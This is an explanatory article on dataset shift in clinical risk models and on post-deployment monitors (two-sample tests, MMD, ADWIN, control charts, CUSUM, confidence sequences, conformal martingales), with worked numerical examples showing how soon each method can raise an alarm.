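# Dataset-shift detection and post-deployment monitoring as early warning of model failure

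## Kinds of shift, kinds of monitor, and what counts as a warning in time

A clinical risk model is a formula that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the patient will deteriorate and need intensive care within a day. Developers fit the formula to past records, test it on records they kept out of the fitting, and install it in the hospital's software. Later, the laboratory may replace its test for troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) with a more sensitive one, so that a detectable level no longer means what it used to. An update to the record system may also change the definition of a field. In both cases, the formula still receives a number and produces a score, and no error message appears because no step in the software has failed.

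Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, list both of these changes among the common causes of trouble, along with ordinary events such as a hospital merger or a new reimbursement rule. Dataset shift, the general name for the problem, is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes on which developers built a model and the one it now meets. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton write in *Failing Loudly* (2018) that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" under such shifts. Monitors are an attempt to provide a warning. These statistical procedures run alongside the model and raise an alarm when something about its data or results has changed. They are far from standard. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*,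 cite a review in which only 9 percent of the AI healthcare tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's register had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### One distribution, factored two ways

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the patient deteriorates and y = 0 if not. The joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

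In the first factorisation, p(x) is how common each kind of patient is and p(y|x) is the risk for each kind. In the second, p(y) is how common the outcome is and p(x|y) describes what patients with and without the outcome look like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sorts the main types of shift by which of these distributions stay the same. Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), and label shift changes p(y) but not p(x|y). Under concept shift both conditional distributions change, so the same kind of patient has a different risk, and patients with the outcome look different too.

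As an example, an imaginary model has a single input, which is whether a certain blood marker is high. Of the 1,000 patients in the development data, 200 had a high marker, and 60 of those deteriorated. Of the 800 with a normal marker, 40 deteriorated. The model therefore gives a score of 30 percent to anyone with a high marker and 5 percent to everyone else. The overall rate of deterioration is 10 percent.

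Suppose the hospital starts taking transfers from smaller hospitals, and the share of patients with a high marker doubles to 40 percent. If the risk at each marker level is unchanged, this is covariate shift. Staff see twice as many high scores, and 150 patients in 1,000 deteriorate instead of 100, but every score is still correct.

If an outbreak instead doubles the rate of deterioration to 20 percent, while a high marker still turns up in 60 percent of those who deteriorate and just under 16 percent of those who do not, the change is called label shift. By Bayes' rule, a high marker now carries a risk of 49 percent and a normal one a risk of 11 percent, but the model still predicts 30 and 5 percent. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give a similar example in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. A model from a hospital where 10 percent of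 patients have sepsis may underpredict risk in one where 20 percent do.

To illustrate concept shift, suppose a new treatment halves the risk for patients with a high marker, from 30 to 15 percent. These patients still make up 20 percent of the total, so the distributions of inputs and scores are the same as in development, and no test on either can detect the change. But the model still predicts a 30 percent risk for these patients, which is now twice their actual risk.

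| | Share with high marker | True risk, high marker | True risk, normal marker | Average score | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 40% | 30% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Label shift | 24% | 49% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 15% | 5% | 10% | 7% |

In the label-shift row, someone who had only the inputs would see only that the share of high markers rose from 20 to 24 percent. A covariate shift could produce the same rise with the old risks intact, but the overall rate would then be 11 percent instead of 20. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that estimates that assume label shift tend to differ conspicuously from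 those that assume covariate shift, and here they differ by almost a factor of two.

Real shifts mix the three kinds, so the terms describe the components of a change better than they describe whole events. When the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, the pandemic had altered both the mix of patients and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which both the event rate and the relation of predictors to outcome changed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* even drops the requirement that p(y|x) stay fixed under covariate shift, because an unmeasured predictor can easily change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classifies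 the pandemic's effect on models of hospital census as concept drift, though the cause it gives, admissions moving towards sicker patients, is at least partly a change in inputs.

### Ranking and calibration

Whether a shift has made a model worse depends on the measure. Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients by risk. The usual summary, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent will have the outcome.

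A model can keep one and lose the other. Take five groups of 100 patients, and let some fault double every score:

| Correct score | Score after the fault | Patients who deteriorate, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 2 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 |

The faulty scores still rank the groups correctly by risk, so AUROC is 0.78 with or without the fault. It is below 1 because 60 patients in the riskiest group stay well. But the faulty scores predict a total of 154 deteriorations when only 77 occur, and a ward that calls a doctor at a score of 20 percent or higher now does so for 300 patients instead of 200.

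Statisticians usually summarise calibration by regressing the outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With the slope held at 1, an intercept below 0 means the predicted risks are too high overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high predictions too high and low predictions too low.

The blood-marker model shows why the choice of monitoring measure matters. Its AUROC is 0.72 in the development data, 0.74 after the covariate shift, 0.72 after the label shift and 0.62 after the concept shift. A team that tracked only AUROC would see a slight improvement after the covariate shift, which did not damage the scores, and no change after the label shift, which made every score wrong. Label shift does not change AUROC because AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with the outcome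 and among patients without it, and label shift by definition leaves both distributions unchanged.

### What a monitor can track, and when the data arrive

A monitor can track four things. Inputs are available at the moment of prediction or a little before. Outputs, the model's scores, are available as soon as it has run, and Guan and colleagues describe comparing a recent window of scores with an earlier reference window. Tracking scores adds no new information about the patients, because the scores are a function of the inputs, but it condenses many inputs into one number and leaves out input changes that don't affect the scores.

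Operational signals record how data reach the model, such as whether inputs are missing or late and whether fields have changed. Like inputs and outputs, they are available at the moment of prediction. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, measured missingness as the proportion of expected input fields that were unavailable when each of four hospital systems ran. A monitor that uses only inputs, outputs and operational signals is label-free because it doesn't use the label, the true outcome against which someone will eventually check the prediction.

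Outcomes are the only direct evidence of a model's accuracy, but they arrive after a label delay, the time between a prediction and its true outcome. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the delay was typically 24 to 72 hours for transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for an adverse outcome after a scan, and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. The delay can also depend on what the outcome is. *DEPLOYR*, a Stanford framework for running models inside the medical record, pairs each stored prediction with its label once that label is observable. For readmission within 30 days, a return to hospital can be recorded on day 3, but a patient's failure to return is certain only on day 30. Using only the labels available before day 30 would therefore overstate the readmission rate.

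How much a delay in labels matters depends on how quickly the model fails. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model for mental-health care whose data drifted over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, with an alarm set to fire when precision (the share of positive predictions that prove correct) fell by more than 5 percent. When labels came a week late, the alarm fired several steps later. When they came a month late, it never fired during the simulation. The month-late result follows almost directly from the setup, since a month is 18 of the 20 steps, but the same problem applies to any hospital whose outcomes take longer to arrive than its model takes to fail.

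One partial remedy is to check predictions against a proxy outcome that is known sooner. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest that the team behind a model of 30-day survival could track how well it predicts 5-day survival, as a "canary". They argue that such a proxy does not need to meet the standard for a trial endpoint, because a false alarm does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment.

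Some problems with outcome data remain even after the outcomes are known. If a score prompts treatment and the treatment works, the predicted event never happens, and a correct prediction is recorded as false. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe a readmission model whose high scores lead clinicians to book follow-up visits. The proportion of predictions that come true then looks worse than it should for high-risk patients and better than it should for low-risk patients, so monitoring can raise an alarm about a successful model or miss a failing one.

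### A warning in time

A model failure is described here by four events: onset, when the shift begins; the alarm, if there is one; recognition, when people realise that the model is failing; and harm, which starts when a wrong score first changes someone's care. Harm may well come before recognition. Dolin and colleagues point out that patients may already have suffered from a decline by the time clinicians notice it.

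Detection delay is the time from the onset of a shift to the alarm. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the day people recognised the failure, and it is negative if they recognised it before the alarm. Suppose a shift begins on 1 March, a monitor of inputs raises an alarm on 15 March, and doctors complain on 10 April. The detection delay is 14 days and the lead time is 26 days. If the monitor instead needed 14 days of outcome data, and outcomes arrived 30 days late, it would raise its alarm on 14 April, four days after the doctors complained. A slow drift has no single day of onset, so the fairest starting point is the day performance fell by more than the hospital had decided to tolerate.

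Both measures matter because, in the view of Feng and colleagues (2023), the purpose of a monitor is to minimise exposure to a faulty model as well as to estimate how its performance has changed. At 100 patients a day, a 14-day detection delay means that a faulty model produces 1,400 scores before anyone starts looking for the cause.

A monitor's warning should be compared with how soon people would notice the failure themselves. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) observes that model maintenance has long relied on complaints from users. Users sometimes notice problems quickly, and some changes, such as software updates and new clinical guidelines, are announced. But people can know about a change without knowing that it has broken a model, so lead time is measured back from when they would learn of the failure.

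A monitor can detect shifts sooner if it is allowed more false alarms. A chart with tight enough limits will catch any shift on the first day, but it will also go off most weeks when nothing has changed. In a simulated example from the 2022 paper by Feng and colleagues, a chart with limits set for a false-alarm rate of 0.05 raised an alarm at the thirty-fifth patient, for a shift that began at the thirtieth. That delay of five patients is impressive, but the model was hypothetical and had two inputs. If a hospital ran twenty independent charts, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the same period, it would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

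An alarm can also correctly detect a shift that does no harm. Dolin and colleagues separate two tests that teams often conflate. One checks whether the distribution has changed at all. The other checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ fixed beforehand, that is, whether M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is the performance before deployment and M₁ is the performance now. The covariate shift in the blood-marker example would trigger the first test even though every score remained correct. Even a measurable loss may not matter much in clinical practice. Cabanillas Silva (2024) reported calibration shifts in models for delirium and sepsis that had no impact on the models' clinical utility, as judged by decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alerts against unnecessary ones. A harmful shift is therefore one that worsens a stated measure of performance, and teams need to choose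 the measure and tolerance before the alarm.

Finally, someone must be able to act on the warning. A hospital knows whom to call if it learns that a laboratory field has been empty since Tuesday's update, but it has nothing to repair if it learns only that the inputs differ from last year's. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care in which each monitoring plan specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do.

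A monitor would have caught a failure in time only if its alarm came before people noticed, pointed to an action, and came with few enough false alarms for staff to tolerate. No single kind of evidence can establish all of this. A theorem can show what a given type of monitor cannot detect under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in hospitals. Experiments with artificial shifts give exact delays and error rates because the experimenter knows when the shift began, but the experimenter also chose the shift. Replaying a detector over past hospital records tests it on a real change, though usually one the researchers already knew about when they picked the settings. Long follow-up of calibration can show how fast models go wrong and in which direction, but not whether an alarm would have fired in time. Case reports give the date when people noticed a failure, but only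 for failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. Only monitoring a model in use can show that an alarm reached someone who then acted on it, and even there nobody can count the failures that both the monitor and the staff missed.

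## How drift detectors and control charts raise an alarm

A drift detector reduces recent data to a single number and raises an alarm when that number crosses a limit. The number might measure how far this month's inputs differ from last year's, or how far predictions differ from outcomes. The limit sets how often the detector goes off when nothing has changed.

### Comparing new patients with old ones

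The simplest detectors do not need outcome data. They compare a sample of earlier patients, usually from the development data, with a sample of recent ones using a two-sample test, which checks whether both samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distribution has not changed. A monitor typically raises an alarm when the p-value falls below 0.05.

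The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one numeric input at a time. Take creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. For any value z, let F_old(z) be the share of old patients with a creatinine of z or lower, and F_new(z) the same share among recent patients. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 70 percent of old patients but only 60 percent of recent ones have a creatinine of 1.0 or lower, D is at least 0.10. With 1,000 patients in each sample, D would exceed 0.061 by chance only 5 percent of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm.

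A model with 100 inputs needs 100 of these tests, and on average five will give a false alarm each time the monitor runs. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests K, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because it is valid however the inputs depend on each other. The correction makes each test less sensitive. In the example, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.061 to 0.091.

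Testing inputs one at a time misses changes in how they occur together. If fever and a high white-cell count used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones, but each is as common as before, no test raises an alarm. Large samples create the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference is then likely to raise one. With 100,000 patients in each sample, a gap of 0.006 is enough to trigger a single test. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference of this kind in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on them gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the paper's own check for harm rated the shift harmless.

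Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs together. It relies on a kernel, a function κ(a, b) that scores the similarity of two patients, from 1 for identical patients down towards 0 for very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues used

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

with σ set to the median distance between patients in the pooled data. A kernel implicitly maps each patient to a point in a space with very many dimensions. The average of these points over a sample is the sample's mean embedding, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. Nobody has to compute the points themselves, because the squared distance works out as

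MMD² = (average similarity among old patients) + (average similarity among new patients) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new patients)

The blood-marker model from the previous section has only one input, so MMD² is easy to calculate by hand. In this example, two patients with the same marker level have a similarity of 1, and two with different levels have a similarity of 0.37. When the share of patients with a high marker level rises from 20 to 40 percent, the average similarity is about 0.798 among old patients, 0.698 among new ones and 0.723 between the groups. MMD² is therefore about 0.05. If nothing had changed, it would be close to 0.

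A permutation test checks whether an MMD² of 0.05 is larger than chance would explain. The monitor pools all the patients, then shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among them and recomputes MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD² of at least 0.05.

MMD can detect the change in fever and white-cell counts that the single-input tests missed, but it depends heavily on the kernel. If σ is too small, all patients look different, and if it is too large, they all look the same. With many irrelevant inputs, the distances between patients are mostly noise, and the test loses power. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the sample size, so two samples of 10,000 patients require about 200 million similarities. Rabanser and colleagues stopped running the kernel tests at 1,000 new samples for this reason.

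The shuffling also has a weakness, because it treats the records as interchangeable. If 1,000 records come from 200 patients with five records each, shuffling them one by one separates each patient's records and underestimates chance differences, so the monitor raises too many false alarms. Dolin and colleagues note that all the two-sample tests they recommend assume the data within each period are independent.

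A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old patients from new ones. The monitor splits both samples in half, trains the classifier on the first halves and tests it on the second. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so the number of correct answers on N test patients follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. With 1,000 test patients, the chance of getting 527 or more right by guessing is less than 5 percent.

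The classifier also ranks the new patients by how much they differ from the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest asking an expert to label only the most unusual cases and checking the clinical model's accuracy on those, which gives a rough idea of harm from a few labels. This cannot give the overall accuracy, because the sample is deliberately unrepresentative. One common mistake is to test the classifier on the patients it trained on, where it will find a difference even between two random samples. Another is to leave in a field that always changes with time, such as an admission number, which lets the classifier separate old patients from new almost perfectly for a reason unrelated to their health.

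Black-box shift detection runs both samples through the deployed model and applies the same tests to the model's outputs instead of its inputs. For a model with one risk score, a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov test replaces 100, so the monitor needs no correction for multiple testing. If the model outputs only yes or no, the monitor can use a chi-squared test, which adds up (O − E)²/E across categories, where O is the observed count in each category and E is the count expected if old and new patients had the same rates.

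The method has a mathematical justification when the change is a label shift. In the blood-marker model, 60 percent of patients who deteriorate have a high score, against 15.6 percent of those who do not. If π is the rate of deterioration,

share with a high score = 0.60 π + 0.156 (1 − π)

The two percentages stay fixed and differ, so any change in π changes the share of high scores. With more than two outcomes, the same holds if the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each answer for each true outcome) is invertible. If label shift really happened, solving the equation for π also estimates the new outcome rate.

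The signal can be weak, though. In the earlier label-shift example, the share of high scores rises only from 20 to 24.4 percent. To detect that rise four times out of five at the 5 percent significance level, a hospital would need about 1,400 patients in each sample. Some changes in the patients don't affect the scores at all, for example when a fall in age cancels out a rise in heart rate. Rabanser and colleagues say such cases are trivial to construct, but guess that they are very rare when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

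### Testing again every week

A significance level of 5 percent is the false-alarm rate for a single test, but a monitor tests repeatedly. If a hospital runs one test a week on new patients and nothing changes, it should expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. These figures are for a single chart, after any correction for multiple inputs.

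Testing an accumulating pool of data causes the same trouble. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a stream of random yes-or-no results that were positive 60 percent of the time. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound for the average, designed to be wrong 10 percent of the time. It was wrong about that often when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. But when they recomputed it as data arrived and counted a run as a failure if the bound had ever been wrong, the failure rate soon exceeded 10 percent.

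A team could divide its 5 percent false-alarm allowance among all future tests, for example by giving test number i a share proportional to 1/i². A weekly test would then run at a significance level of about 0.00001 by the end of the first year, and only a very large shift would set it off. Podkopaev and Ramdas found such corrections much less sensitive than methods designed for continuous use. The correction treats each test as a separate risk of error, although tests on consecutive days share nearly all their patients.

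### Checking predictions against outcomes

When outcomes have arrived, a monitor can refit the calibration regression on a rolling window of recent patients:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (log-odds of the predicted risk)

Suppose the model predicts a risk of 10 percent for a group of patients and 15 percent of them have the outcome. With the slope b held at 1, the intercept a is 0.46. In a window of 200 such patients, the standard error of the intercept is about 0.24 when the model is correct, so 0.46 is only borderline evidence of a problem. In a window of 1,000, the standard error is about 0.11 and the evidence is strong. But at 50 patients a day, a window of 1,000 covers 20 days, and for the first week after a shift it contains mostly patients seen before it.

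The right window length depends on how fast the data change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a sliding window of 2,000 patients to update its models for hospitalised COVID-19 patients. This length came from combining sample-size formulas with a search over window lengths.

The intercept and slope detect different faults, so tracking one is not enough. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated populations whose event rate rose or fell steadily. The slope stayed within 0.02 of 1, while the intercept of a model that was never updated moved further from 0 at every check. Both can also look normal when only the mid-range predictions are wrong. An alternative is to refit the whole model on recent patients and compare its coefficients with the original ones. A simulation based on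 deaths after lung transplants, whose abstract was reposted by Physician's Weekly, compared this "direct approach" with calibration regression. Refitting can show which predictor's coefficient changed, but it requires estimating many more quantities from the same patients.

*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that combines a continuously updated calibration curve with a window that adjusts its own length. The curve shows the currently observed risk at each level of predicted risk. The system updates the curve by online stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the curve's coefficients a little after each new outcome instead of refitting it to all the data.

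A simplified version with the regression above as its curve shows how this works. Let r be the risk that the curve currently gives for a patient, and let y be 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 if not. When y arrives, the coefficients change to

a + η (y − r)

b + η (y − r) × (log-odds of the predicted risk)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.01. Consider patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent, and suppose the curve agrees with the model. Each patient who has the outcome raises a by 0.008, and each one who does not lowers it by 0.002. If 20 percent have the outcome, these changes cancel out on average. If the true risk has risen to 30 percent, a goes up by an average of 0.001 per patient at first, and the curve gradually climbs away from the predictions. A larger η lets the curve follow a shift more quickly but also makes it jump around more when nothing has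 changed.

The second part of the system tracks the gap between the predictions and the curve, and looks for an increase with an adaptive sliding window. The best-known algorithm of this type is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing. It works as follows:

1. Add the newest error to the window.
2. Try every way of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part, and calculate the average error in each.
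3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold θ at any cut, report drift and discard the older data. Otherwise keep everything and wait for the next error.

The window therefore grows while the errors are stable and shrinks after a change. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* explains that θ comes from the Hoeffding bound, a general limit on how far an average of bounded numbers can stray by chance. The standard form is

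θ = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ is the error rate that the team is willing to accept. Dividing δ by n allows for the many possible cuts. *One or two things we know about concept drift* presents ADWIN as a way to combine evidence across time points instead of running a separate two-sample test at each.

This basic threshold is very conservative. With 1,000 errors on each side of the cut and δ at 0.05, θ is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector would miss a rise in the average calibration error from 2 to 7 percentage points, which could matter a great deal to a ward. Versions that use the actual variance of the errors do better, and *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes one of them. Raising δ also makes the detector more sensitive. *Driftage*, a software framework for drift detection,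 tunes δ separately for each data stream because no single value suits them all.

ADWIN compares only averages, so it detects no change if errors that used to lie between 0.3 and 0.7 become a mixture of 0s and 1s with the same average. Its Hoeffding bound also assumes that errors are independent. When ADWIN is applied to a moving calibration curve, neighbouring errors are similar because the curve hardly moves from one patient to the next, so δ still controls sensitivity but is no longer a literal false-alarm rate.

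An adaptive window is useful in practice because of the data it keeps after an alarm. In their simulations, Davis and colleagues found that the remaining window consisted mainly of patients from after the onset of drift. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, presented it as a main feature of the system that each alert comes with data staff can use to update the model.

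### Control charts

Factories developed control charts to decide when a machine needed attention. As Feng and colleagues explain, the charts distinguish two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is the scatter of a process that is working normally, such as the errors a blood-pressure model makes because blood pressure is hard to predict. Special-cause variation comes from a change in the process, such as new treatment guidelines. A chart plots a statistic over time, with limits wide enough to contain most of the common-cause variation.

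A p-chart plots a proportion. If the normal rate is p₀ and each point summarises n patients, the usual limits are

p₀ ± 3 √( p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

If 50 patients a day each have a score of 10 percent, each weekly point covers 350 patients, and the control limits are 5.2 and 14.8 percent. If nothing changes, a point falls outside these limits about once in six years. If the event rate jumps to 15 percent, slightly more than half of the points fall above the upper limit, and an alarm takes about two weeks on average, plus the label delay. If the rate rises only to 12 percent, about 6 percent of points cross the limit, and the chart takes four months on average to raise an alarm. The same chart can also track any proportion that the system records, such as the share of patients who trigger a sepsis alert, without needing outcomes.

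The p-chart is slow to detect small shifts because it judges each week by itself. Seven weeks in a row at 12 percent are strong evidence of a change, but none of the points crosses the limit. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart solves this by plotting λ times the newest value plus 1 − λ times the previous average, so that older values fade out gradually. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence for a particular change:

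S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + L_t)

Here L_t is the log-likelihood ratio for patient t, which measures how much better the outcome fits the shifted rate than the normal one. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. S has a floor of 0 because a large negative value built up over a long quiet period would delay the alarm after a later shift.

For a shift from 10 to 15 percent, a patient with the event adds ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 to the sum, and a patient without it subtracts 0.057, since ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057. As long as the true rate is 10 percent, the sum falls by an average of 0.011 per patient and keeps returning to 0. At 15 percent, it rises by an average of

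0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates, which measures how much evidence each patient provides for telling the rates apart. If a hospital accepts one false alarm per 10,000 patients, the standard first approximation sets h at ln(10,000) = 9.21. The expected delay is then about 9.21/0.0122, or 750 patients, which is 15 days at 50 patients a day. If the outcome takes 30 days to establish, the alarm comes about 45 days after the shift.

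This calculation and the other rows of the table are the reference's own. Each of those rows assumes a chart designed for the size of shift it lists.

| Event rate after the shift (10% before) | Evidence per patient | Patients needed | Days to see them, at 50 a day | Days to alarm with a 30-day outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 4,380 | 88 | 118 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 750 | 15 | 45 |
| 20% | 0.0444 | 210 | 4 | 34 |

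The approximation is very conservative. It guarantees an average of at least 10,000 patients between false alarms, but a closer calculation gives about a million for the 15 percent chart. Lowering h to about 4.6 would reduce that average to the permitted 10,000 and cut the delay from 750 patients to about 300, or six days. The alarm would then come 36 days after the shift instead of 45. For a shift of this size, most of that time is the 30-day wait for outcomes, which no choice of threshold can shorten.

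A CUSUM is reliable only if its baseline is accurate. Feng and colleagues note that it assumes the mean and variance before the shift are known. If the normal rate in the example were 11 percent instead of 10, the chart with the lower threshold would give false alarms about three times as often. If it were above 12.4 percent, the sum would climb steadily even though nothing had changed. Seasonal illness can have a similar effect, and Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected seasonal pattern and charting only the deviations from it. When patients have different scores, a chart can use each patient's predicted risk as the normal rate.

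Charting overall accuracy makes an alarm harder to interpret, because the average error can rise when the hospital admits patients whose outcomes are harder to predict, even if the risk for any given kind of patient has not changed. Feng and colleagues point to generalised likelihood ratio tests as a way to distinguish a change in patient mix from a change in risk. For each possible date of change, such a test refits the model to the patients seen since then and measures how much better the refitted model explains their outcomes than the original does. A change in patient mix alone gives the refitted model no systematic advantage. These tests usually need a model with a simple mathematical form, so a team with a neural network would apply them to a regression that recalibrates the network's scores. Charting AUROC adds to the delay, because it has no value for a single patient and a team has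 to calculate it in batches.

### Limits that hold however often someone looks

CUSUM charts keep false alarms rare, but any chart that runs long enough will eventually give one. Podkopaev and Ramdas set a stricter target, which is that the probability of ever giving a false alarm should be at most δ, even if the monitor runs forever. They also count an alarm as false if the shift does only tolerable harm. Their null hypothesis is

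R_T ≤ R_S + ε

where R_S is the model's risk (its average loss, such as the share of wrong predictions) on data from before deployment, R_T is its risk now, and ε is the tolerated increase.

Neither risk is known exactly, so the method uses a bound for each. Before deployment, the team computes an upper confidence bound U on R_S from a labelled sample. Afterwards, each new outcome updates a lower confidence bound L_t on R_T. The monitor goes off when

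L_t > U + ε

The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, meaning that, with high probability, they are all correct simultaneously. An ordinary 95 percent bound is guaranteed to hold with its stated probability only at a single sample size chosen in advance. If U and the whole sequence L₁, L₂, … each fail with probability at most δ/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The proof makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it requires a bounded loss, because one enormous error could otherwise outweigh all the others.

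An alarm requires a larger rise in error than the stated tolerance suggests. In one of their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas estimated the pre-deployment error rate R_S from 1,000 labelled cases, and its upper confidence bound U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With the same margin, a monitor for a model with a measured error rate of 10 percent and a tolerance of 5 points cannot raise an alarm until the data show that the error rate exceeds 17.5 percent. A hospital that wanted to intervene at 15 percent would need a larger pre-deployment sample or a smaller tolerance ε.

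A long record of good performance can also hide a recent failure, because when the data drift, the method tests the average risk since deployment began. Suppose a model makes 10 percent errors for its first 10,000 patients and 20 percent after that. The running average does not reach 15 percent until the model has seen another 10,000 patients. A team can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This weakens the lifetime guarantee to one of at least 1/δ observations, on average, before a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for detecting changes and finds that its expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift has increased the model's loss, so severe failures lead to alarms sooner than mild ones.

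*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different kind of sequential test, the conformal test martingale. The test first ranks each new prediction error among the errors on a labelled calibration set. The share of errors at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random, is a conformal p-value. As long as old and new data are exchangeable (their order carries no information), these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model gets worse, small p-values become more common.

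The test then bets on the p-values. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each patient by

1 + e (p − 0.5)

where e is −1 for a bet on small values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and no strategy based on past values can expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee. The probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c, so a monitor with a limit of 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm.

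Podkopaev and Ramdas had already raised objections to this kind of test. It detects any departure from exchangeability, harmful or not, and in their simulations it behaved much the same under slow harmless and slow harmful drift. If the shift was present from the first observation, the test had no earlier data to compare with and could not detect it. Even after a successful detection, the wealth could fall again as the shifted data became the norm. WATCH avoids the problem of a shift present from the start because it has a calibration set from before deployment.

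WATCH adjusts for harmless shifts in the mix of patients by giving each calibration patient a weight. A classifier is trained to tell old patients from new ones, and its output is used to estimate how much more common each kind of patient has become. If the hospital now treats twice as many people over 80, calibration patients over 80 count for about twice as much relative to the rest. As long as the weights are accurate and the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed, the p-values stay evenly spread, so a new patient mix alone need not set off an alarm.

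A second martingale tracks only the inputs. It determines when reweighting starts and helps identify the cause of an alarm. If both martingales have grown, WATCH diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the main one has grown, it diagnoses a concept shift. This partly answers Dolin and colleagues' criticism that conformal monitoring fails to distinguish these two kinds of shift. But the diagnosis depends on the second martingale's power to detect a change in inputs. If it misses a subtle change, WATCH could misclassify that change as a concept shift.

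The guarantee also depends on several conditions. The first four versions of *WATCH* omitted one that the proof needed, that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the condition in the fifth version, after giving a counterexample with three observations, and state that it holds in the covariate-shift setting of their experiments. Hospital data can violate it, because a patient's third blood test depends more on the second than on the first, and a ward's patients today depend on who was there yesterday. Dolin and colleagues similarly point out that correlations over time, within sites and between treatments routinely violate exchangeability.

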